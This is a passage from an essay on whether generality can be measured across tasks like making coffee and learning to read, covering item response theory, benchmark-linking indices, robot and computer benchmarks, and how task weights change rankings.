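$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the test-taker's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is one half. The slope $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with ability.

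For example, the non-profit RoboCurve had language models control two robot arms. According to Berliner Zeitung, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded at a trickier task in only 2 of 20. We can turn each result into a difference between ability and difficulty by taking the logarithm of successes over failures. If both slopes are 1, the results are

$$\ln\frac{19}{1} \approx 2.9 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln\frac{2}{18} \approx -2.2$$

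The trickier task is therefore about 5.1 units more difficult. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 put the block in the bowl 8 times out of 20, which places its ability about 3.3 units below Astra's. Without testing Fable on the trickier task, we can then predict that its chance of success would be less than half a per cent.

This works because both models attempted the block task. Suppose instead that some machines take only the reading test, others take only the coffee test, and we estimate that both tests have a difficulty of 1. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so we could add 3 to the difficulty of the coffee test and to the ability of every coffee robot without changing any prediction. That would make coffee far more difficult than reading, while subtracting 3 would make it far easier. Testing more machines of each kind wouldn't help, because the results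 would fit either shift equally well.

A machine that takes both tests can link them. If it passes 88 per cent of reading assessments and makes coffee in 27 per cent of homes, and the slopes are equal, then coffee is 3 units harder than reading. But a second machine with good hands and poor comprehension might have the opposite results, which would make reading 3 units harder. The formula gives each machine only one ability, so it can't fit both. The estimated difference in difficulty would depend on how many machines of each kind we tested.

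We could also link the two tests by including some of the same questions in both. For example, reading machines and coffee robots could both answer questions about a coffee machine's manual, which would show how they compare at reading manuals. But to compare the whole tests this way, we would have to assume that the same ability also determines which machines can pour coffee.

### Epoch's index

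*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula to compare AI benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single item and replaces the chance of success with the model's score. Epoch AI now uses this method, with newer results and different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but they had scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, or about a fifth. To make sure the benchmarks overlapped, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Shifting or stretching all the numbers doesn't have to change the predictions, so they fixed the scale by giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

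WinoGrande consists of short sentences with a gap, such as "The cup didn't fit under the spout because the ___ was too tall", and the model must choose which of two words belongs there. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of about 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande. The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is far above both models' capabilities.

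The method works fairly well for the tests it covers. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for about 81 per cent of the variation on average. But some models are better at certain kinds of work than a single number can show. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimised their models for different things.

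If coding and picture tasks already fit poorly on a single scale, making coffee and learning to read would probably fit worse. A model that controls only a robot arm can't take a test in mathematics or reading, so its results can't link the two tasks. Language models that control robots, such as Astra, can provide a link, but few exist and their results depend on the equipment around them.

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the equipment matters. The study tested several ways of controlling the same robot in 50 simulated variants of a real home. Astra earned 32.4 per cent of the available points for handling objects when it controlled the robot entirely by writing code, and 42.5 per cent when it could also call on a model trained to move the robot. On tasks in which something changed unexpectedly, such as a coffee machine moving while the robot poured beans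 into it, the score rose from 27.1 to 50.8. Astra would score the same on a reading test with or without that model, so the link would give two different difficulties for the household tasks.

The models also ranked differently on different household abilities. Using code alone, Astra scored higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon at handling objects, 32.4 to 29.2. Argon scored higher at working out which drink or snack a person would want, 80.0 to 38.3. The coffee test requires both abilities, and a single number for each model can't represent both rankings.

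Mao and colleagues repeated some of the tests in the real home, with 30 instances of each task. Astra's average over the five abilities they tested was 34.2 in simulation and 31.9 in reality, which is encouraging for linking robots' results through simulators. But they had collected the training demonstrations in the same home, so this doesn't show how well the results would carry over to another home. On open-ended jobs such as preparing for guests, Astra earned only 8.7 per cent of the points in simulation and 6.0 per cent in reality.

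Low scores also make it hard to tell how difficult a task is. If a robot's ability is 3 units below a task's difficulty, and the slope is 1, it should succeed about 5 per cent of the time, and so has about a 62 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. A robot 10 units below would almost always fail all ten times. So when Gemini 3.7 Flash failed all ten attempts to place a mug, the result showed that the task was too difficult for it, but gave little evidence of how much too difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks partly because few models have done well on them.

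Even a well-linked scale would only show which test was more difficult. We could get closer to measuring generality by using the same data to check how well scores on one test predict success at others. Ho, Denain and colleagues did something similar with METR's time horizon. Their combined capability score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of models' horizons, compared with 75 per cent for a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The median among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent.

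If success at making coffee predicted success at more kinds of task than success at reading did, that would be some evidence that making coffee is the more general task. But companies that can afford to train a model well usually train it on many things at once, so scores can rise together even when one skill doesn't help with another. And if nearly every robot fails at making coffee, the coffee results can't predict anything.

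### The same models on computers and robots

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving the same machines both kinds of task. Its benchmark has 110 tasks on computers and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot at a table. In each task, the model must reach a goal while following an unusual rule, such as stacking objects in a particular order. It learns the rule from a written description or from a video of somebody following it. Every task has three versions with different rules, so a model that always does what seems natural can pass at most one. The models work through the same kind of screen for both kinds of task, and a person completed every version through that screen to check that it was possible.

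The tasks test three levels of generalisation. At the lowest level, the model gets the same situation it saw in the demonstration. At the middle level, it gets a new instance in the same environment. At the highest level, it has to follow the same rule in a new environment, which for the robot means a different arm, a different table and different physical properties such as friction. The three levels are like making coffee in the same kitchen again, making it there with the cups in different places, and making it in another house with a different body.

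The levels matter most for weaker models that learn from video. On 13 computer tasks, their success rate fell from 84.6 per cent in the demonstrated situation to 46.2 per cent with new instances, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra stayed above 84 per cent. The weaker models had apparently been copying much of what they saw. Similarly, a robot that makes coffee in the kitchen where it trained may not be able to do so in another kitchen.

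The main results compare six models, mostly on new instances. The table gives their success with written rules. Its last column shows how much harder the robot tasks were for each model, calculated using the formula from item response theory with all slopes set to 1.

| Model | Computer tasks (%) | Robot tasks (%) | Average of the two (%) | Extra difficulty of robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 | 26.0 | 53.9 | 2.6 |
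| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 | 24.0 | 49.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5 | 0.0 | 17.7 | No finite estimate |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 14.1 | No finite estimate |

If one ability explained both kinds of task and the slopes were equal, the last column would be the same in every row. The difference is roughly the same for the top three models but much smaller for DeepSeek's. Unequal slopes can't explain all of this variation, because DeepSeek's model did worse than Qwen's on computers but better with the robot. This could partly be chance, since the robot results are only 6 successes against 3 in 50 tasks.

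Robot tasks were harder than computer tasks for all six models, and not because the models misunderstood the rules. In a smaller set of tests with video rules, Astra correctly answered 98 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the robot rules before it started, but completed only about 20 per cent of the tasks. For computer tasks, it answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly and completed 58 per cent of the tasks. Similarly, a machine might correctly answer every question about a coffee maker's manual and still spill the coffee.

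Liu and colleagues average the two domains with equal weight, so that the larger number of computer tasks doesn't dominate:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{computer}} + S_{\text{robot}}\right)$$

This average treats a percentage point on the computer tasks as worth the same as one on the robot tasks. It puts DeepSeek's model just ahead of GLM's, by 17.8 to 17.7. Counting every task equally would put GLM's model ahead, with 39 successes out of 160 to DeepSeek's 32. Neither average shows whether a given robot task is as difficult as a given computer task.

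The benchmark also doesn't directly compare our two tests. Its computer tasks include managing files and playing puzzle games as well as reading, and its robot works only at a table. Liu and colleagues point out that none of the tasks yet combines computers and robots. Making coffee by following an unfamiliar machine's manual, as suggested earlier, would combine the two.

### Succeeding evenly

An average also hides which tasks a machine did well. One machine might do every easy task and no difficult ones, while another with the same average might read superbly but fail at the simplest physical task. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues proposed telling such machines apart by separating a system's capability from its generality.

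Their method starts with a difficulty $h$ for every task. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the system completes. Its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

Generality depends on whether the successes fill up the easy end of the scale. To measure this, they calculate the spread

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

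and define generality as $1/S$. (This $S$ is not the average score in ICLWorld.) A system that does everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite.

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10, and at every level half the tasks are reading and half are physical. One machine does all the tasks up to level 5 and none above. Another does all the reading tasks up to level 10 and no physical ones. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of 0, and the second has a spread of

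$$\sqrt{2 \times 25 - 5^2} = 5$$

which gives it a generality of 0.2. The measure finds the specialist without knowing which tasks involve reading, because the specialist fails half of the easiest tasks.

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried this on the C-test, with 48 people and 12 simple computer systems. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult letter sequences and missed easier ones that followed other kinds of pattern. The comparison works because Levin's measure gives a difficulty for every sequence, whatever its pattern.

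We have no common measure of difficulty for making coffee and reading. Suppose a machine does all the reading tasks up to level 8 on a scale for reading, and all the physical tasks up to level 2 on a scale for physical tasks. If we treat the two scales as the same, its capability is 5, its spread is 3 and its generality is about 0.33. If we instead count physical tasks as four times as difficult as their scale suggests, the machine does everything up to level 8 and nothing beyond, so its generality is infinite, even though it has succeeded at exactly the same tasks.

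The results in ICLWorld have this ambiguity. With written rules, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35 of 36 easy computer tasks but only 2 of 7 easy robot tasks, which makes it look like a specialist. But Liu and colleagues define the levels separately for each domain. An easy computer task means applying a rule to several things within one application, and an easy robot task is a simple manipulation. Opus completed 22 of 37 hard computer tasks. If simple manipulation is about as difficult as those, its results are much more even than they look.

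## Does a measure of generality depend on which tasks are chosen?

Even with a common scale of difficulty, we would have to decide which tasks to put on it and how much each should count. These choices affect measures of how general a system is and of how general a task is. They affect even the simplest kind of measure, which is counting.

### Counting abilities

One way to compare making coffee with learning to read is to count how many of the roadmap's 14 areas of ability each involves. Adams and colleagues link examples from the coffee test to four areas: communication, actuation, social interaction and reasoning. They give no such examples for the reading test, so we have to tally its areas ourselves. Suppose we count an area if passing the test would normally take at least one of the abilities listed under it.

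Both tests then involve perception, memory, attention, social interaction, reasoning, communication, learning, and modelling oneself and others. Reading counts as social interaction because the reader has to work out what characters want, and some curricula include group exercises. Making coffee also involves planning, motivation, actuation and quantitative skill, since the robot has to set its own subgoals, use tools and measure the coffee. Reading also involves emotion, to understand why a character cries, and creation, to suggest how a book could have been better. That makes 12 areas for coffee and 10 for reading.

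Each area has between four and seven subareas, though, and we could count some of those instead. The coffee robot needs all four subareas of actuation: physical skills, tool use, navigation and proprioception (the sense of where one's own body is). A reader arguably needs four of the six subareas of emotion: perceiving emotions, understanding them, sympathy and empathy.

| Way of counting | Coffee | Reading |
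|---|---|---|
| 14 areas as listed | 12 | 10 |
| Emotion split up | 12 | 13 |
| Actuation split up | 15 | 10 |
| Both split up | 15 | 13 |

If we split up emotion, the ranking depends on whether we treat actuation as one ability or four. Neither choice is clearly wrong. The areas on the list also overlap, since sympathy and empathy appear under both emotion and modelling others, and proprioception appears under both perception and actuation. People might also disagree with the tally. For example, someone who thought that judging a book took no creativity would count one fewer area for reading.

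The same choice affects measures of progress. Adams and colleagues suggest that doing well in half of the areas, in several of their scenarios, would be very substantial progress towards AGI, and that a system at 90 per cent would be almost there. A machine that did well in seven of the 14 areas but couldn't move would score 50 per cent. If we counted actuation as four areas instead of one, the same machine would do well in seven of 17 and score 41 per cent. Adams and colleagues say their list is probably neither necessary nor sufficient, and recommend exploring a diverse range of abilities whatever the list.

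### Who draws up the list?

We could list tasks and count how many of them a system can contribute to, which would avoid dividing up the mind. Contributing is a low standard, since a pocket torch can contribute to hundreds of jobs. A stricter measure would credit the share of a job's steps that the system can do, but somebody would have to divide each job into steps.

To compare our two tests this way, we would count the jobs on the list that become easier once a machine can pass each test. Suppose passing the coffee test helps with physical jobs and passing the reading test helps with paperwork. A hotel lists 14 physical jobs and 6 paperwork jobs, so making coffee looks more general. A law office lists 3 physical jobs and 17 paperwork jobs, so learning to read looks more general. Each list may accurately describe what that business needs.

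Researchers' lists can be biased too. Adams and colleagues warn that researchers can easily choose a test environment and then pick only tasks that suit it. Partly for this reason, they started from a list of human abilities. They also named areas that their seven scenarios might neglect, including literature, dance, negotiation and complex rescues. Adding literature and negotiation to a list would probably make learning to read look more general, and adding dance and rescues would probably do the same for making coffee.

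If everyone agreed on one list of tasks, developers could specialise in it, as Thórisson and colleagues warned about any fixed set of tests. Chollet therefore argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that test tasks should be new to both the system and its developers. But somebody still has to choose those tasks, and keeping them secret would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the choice was fair.

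### Weighted averages

Counting gives every item on the list equal weight. A weighted average, like the formula for a system's generality given at the start, lets some items count more. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard similarly define a model's generality as its expected score over a task distribution.

Suppose machine R scores 0.9 on reading and 0.2 on coffee, and machine C scores 0.4 on reading and 0.8 on coffee. If reading has weight $w$ and coffee has the remaining $1-w$, their averages are

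$$R: \; 0.9w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.7w$$

$$C: \; 0.4w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

The two machines have the same average, about 0.58, when $1.1w = 0.6$, which gives $w = 6/11$, or about 0.55. C is more general if reading has less weight than that, and R is more general if it has more. With equal weights, C leads by 0.60 to 0.55, but with a weight of 0.6 on reading, R leads by 0.62 to 0.56.

The number of tasks of each kind can also act as a weight. Suppose a test counts 11 tasks equally, and each machine gets its reading score on six of them and its coffee score on the other five. The machines tie, so whoever adds a twelfth task decides the winner. Real results can be just as close. In ICLWorld, equal weights for the two domains put DeepSeek's model just ahead of GLM's, but a weight of 51 per cent on computer tasks would reverse their order.

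Dhar and colleagues think we can measure generality without a fixed set of important tasks, as long as we test a "diverse and representative sample". In their example, one engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another prepares a robot for all three sports, and it succeeds. This is a good argument for a longer list of tasks, but the second engineer also had a list, and the robot might well fail at a fourth sport.

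A sample of tasks can be representative only of a particular distribution, here the chosen one. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over more tasks makes the estimate more precise, with the error shrinking roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. Testing on 100 tasks instead of 25 would roughly halve the error. But more tasks only improve the estimate of the average for that distribution, so the hotel and the law office could each test a thousand jobs and still disagree about which machine is more general.

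They also recommend looking at how success declines as tasks get harder, as the 2021 measure of generality does, and say this makes the result stable when the distribution changes. That seems too strong, because success at each level of difficulty is still an average over the tasks at that level. Replacing half of the reading tasks with equally difficult physical ones could change that average a lot.

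### Can we prove that the weights matter?

Angshul Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no notion of AGI is independent of the task distribution. His definition has nine conditions. Five require a system to succeed at a broad range of tasks, adapt to a new one, benefit from earlier ones, combine skills, and cope with small changes. The other four require it to pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success, and respect constraints. All nine use averages or probabilities over a chosen distribution of tasks or goals. For example, the condition for breadth is

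$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This means that system $A$, with resources $B$, must score at least $\theta$ on tasks that make up at least $1-\delta$ of the weight in the distribution $\mu$.

Majumdar proves that the same system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a system that does better at some tasks than at others, puts all the weight first on a task it does well and then on one it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. With a pass mark of 0.5, machine R has enough breadth if reading is the only task that counts, but not if making coffee is.

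The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, since a weighted average can change when its weights do. The proof also covers some of the nine conditions only briefly. For example, one condition requires that experience with earlier tasks improve the score on a later one, which a high score alone doesn't show. The general point still seems right, because a system that fails the breadth condition doesn't count as AGI.

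The theorem has fewer practical consequences than it may seem to. Nobody would test for breadth with a distribution that contains only one task. The theorem shows that no ranking holds under every possible weighting, but a ranking could still hold under every weighting people would seriously propose. If everyone agreed that reading should have between 30 and 50 per cent of the weight, they would all rank machine C above machine R. Inflation figures are useful even though they also depend on which goods statisticians include and how they weight them.

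Majumdar also argues that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can undo a claim of AGI, by giving slightly more weight to a task the system fails. But the change has to be large enough to bring the total weight of failed tasks above the tolerated limit $\delta$. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and the tasks a system fails have 2 per cent of the weight. We could then give about 3 per cent of the weight to a new task that it fails, such as making coffee, before the system lost its breadth. Arbitrarily small changes are therefore enough only for systems that are already at the limit.

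### No free lunch

We can't avoid choosing tasks by giving every possible task the same weight. As Chollet describes the no-free-lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when we average their performance over every possible problem.

Suppose a kitchen has three cupboards, each of which may or may not contain coffee. A robot has opened two and has to predict whether the third contains any. There are eight possible arrangements. Whatever the robot found in the first two cupboards, two arrangements remain, one with coffee in the third and one without. If all eight are equally likely, predicting that the third cupboard is like the second is right half the time, as is predicting the opposite or tossing a coin.

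In real kitchens, people tend to keep similar things together. If the third cupboard is like the second in 80 per cent of homes, the first rule is right 80 per cent of the time and its opposite 20 per cent. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a uniform distribution, in which every possible problem is equally likely. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn. Chollet points out that the tasks that matter in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, aren't uniformly distributed.

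The theorem therefore allows some systems to be more general than others in the world we live in. It shows that a system can learn from experience only if it makes suitable assumptions about its world. Weighting all problems equally would hide the difference between good and bad assumptions, so a useful measure of generality has to favour some problems over others. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to environments with short descriptions.

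### Choosing the weights openly

Other researchers accept that a measure has to favour some tasks, and state which ones. Goertzel proposed in 2010 to measure intelligence relative to the environments and goals a system is likely to have. Adams and colleagues describe this work as a variant of Legg and Hutter's definition that allows for a bias towards particular environments and for systems that don't seek rewards. Kitchens would then count for a lot for a household robot, whereas they count for almost nothing under Legg and Hutter's weights. But somebody has to estimate what is likely, and that varies between robots, since one in a hotel will see more coffee machines than one in a school. A task can also be important but unlikely, such as getting people out of a burning house.

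Chollet chooses the range of tasks within human experience. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so we can reasonably call them fit in general, but none of them could survive unprotected on Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in a similar way. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet concludes that even human intelligence is general only within a certain range, and that valuing one range over another is "entirely subjective".

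His formula for intelligence includes this value explicitly. In outline, each task contributes

$$\omega \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. Here $\omega$ is the value we place on doing the task. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution has to differ from what was enough in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge that was there at the start, and experience is the relevant information the system has received since. If two robots make coffee equally well, but one needed four times as much built-in knowledge and practice, it gets a quarter of the credit, other things being equal.

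Chollet gives the coffee test as an example of what he calls broad generalization, the ability to handle unforeseen situations within a category such as household tasks. He reserves "generality" for systems that can handle entirely new kinds of task across the whole human range. He would leave reading and writing out of tests of flexibility and generality, because people acquire these abilities through experience and he wants to test the ability to acquire new ones. He can exclude reading without considering it narrow, since a machine's reading score could reflect a huge amount of training instead of an ability to learn. But a company could train a coffee robot in the same way, so the objection may apply to both tests.

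*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, makes nearly the opposite choice. It also takes humans as the model, but it gives reading and writing a tenth of the total score and leaves out motor skills and touch, in order to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. Some of what the coffee robot needs still counts, including planning, speech recognition and spatial memory. One sample question is whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. But a machine could get a perfect score without being able to lift a cup. The mind is also hard to separate from the moving parts, since a robot with excellent hands will spill the coffee if it controls them badly.

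Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent across ten equally weighted abilities. If they had added bodily skill as an eleventh ability with the same weight, and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, its total would have been about 52 per cent. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, on which GPT-5 did badly. Counting these three as one ability, and weighting the resulting eight equally, would raise GPT-5's score to about 65 per cent.

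Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90 per cent while being unable to store any new long-term memories, which would make it much less useful than one would expect from its score. They recommend reporting a system's score on each ability as well as the total.

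### What survives without weights

If we have separate scores, we can sometimes rank two systems without choosing any weights. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of two systems on task $i$, and $w_i$ the task's weight. The difference between their averages is

$$\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_i w_i b_i = \sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i)$$

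If no $a_i$ is lower than the corresponding $b_i$, the difference can't be negative, whatever the weights. If some $a_i$ is lower, we can make the difference negative by putting all the weight on that task. So one system is at least as general as another under every weighting exactly when it matches or beats the other on every task. Neither machine R nor machine C does this, which is why their order could change.

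Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities. The two models scored equally on storing memories, retrieving them and speed, and GPT-5 scored higher on the other seven. No weighting of the ten abilities could put GPT-4 ahead, so the choice of equal weights affected only the size of the gap.

Dominance still depends on which tasks are on the list. Adding a task can break it. For example, a more detailed test of speed might favour GPT-4, since GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. Once each system is ahead on something, adding more tasks can't restore dominance. If each of ten tasks were equally likely to favour either of two systems, independently of the others, one system would dominate in only 1 case in 512. In practice, a system that does better on one task tends to do better on others, so dominance is more common than that, but it still becomes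 less likely as the list grows.

Another option that needs no weights is to compare systems by their worst scores. Majumdar proves that a system's lowest average over all possible weightings is its score on its worst task. That score is 0.2 for machine R and 0.4 for machine C, so C would rank higher. But if we added a task that neither machine could do at all, such as playing the violin, both would score zero. Majumdar rejects worst-case measures partly for this reason.

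We can apply dominance to tasks as well as systems. One task would be more general than another if learning to do it helped at least as much with every job on the list, and more with some. This condition is so strict that even learning to read doesn't count as more general than long multiplication, because knowing how to multiply helps more with adding up a large bill of quantities than being able to read stories does.

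Ranking reading above multiplication requires only a weak assumption about how jobs are weighted. Suppose reading helps with 12 jobs on a list, and multiplication helps just as much with one other job. Multiplication would rank higher only if that one job had more weight than the other 12 combined. An accountant might weight the jobs that way, but few people looking for a measure of general ability would.
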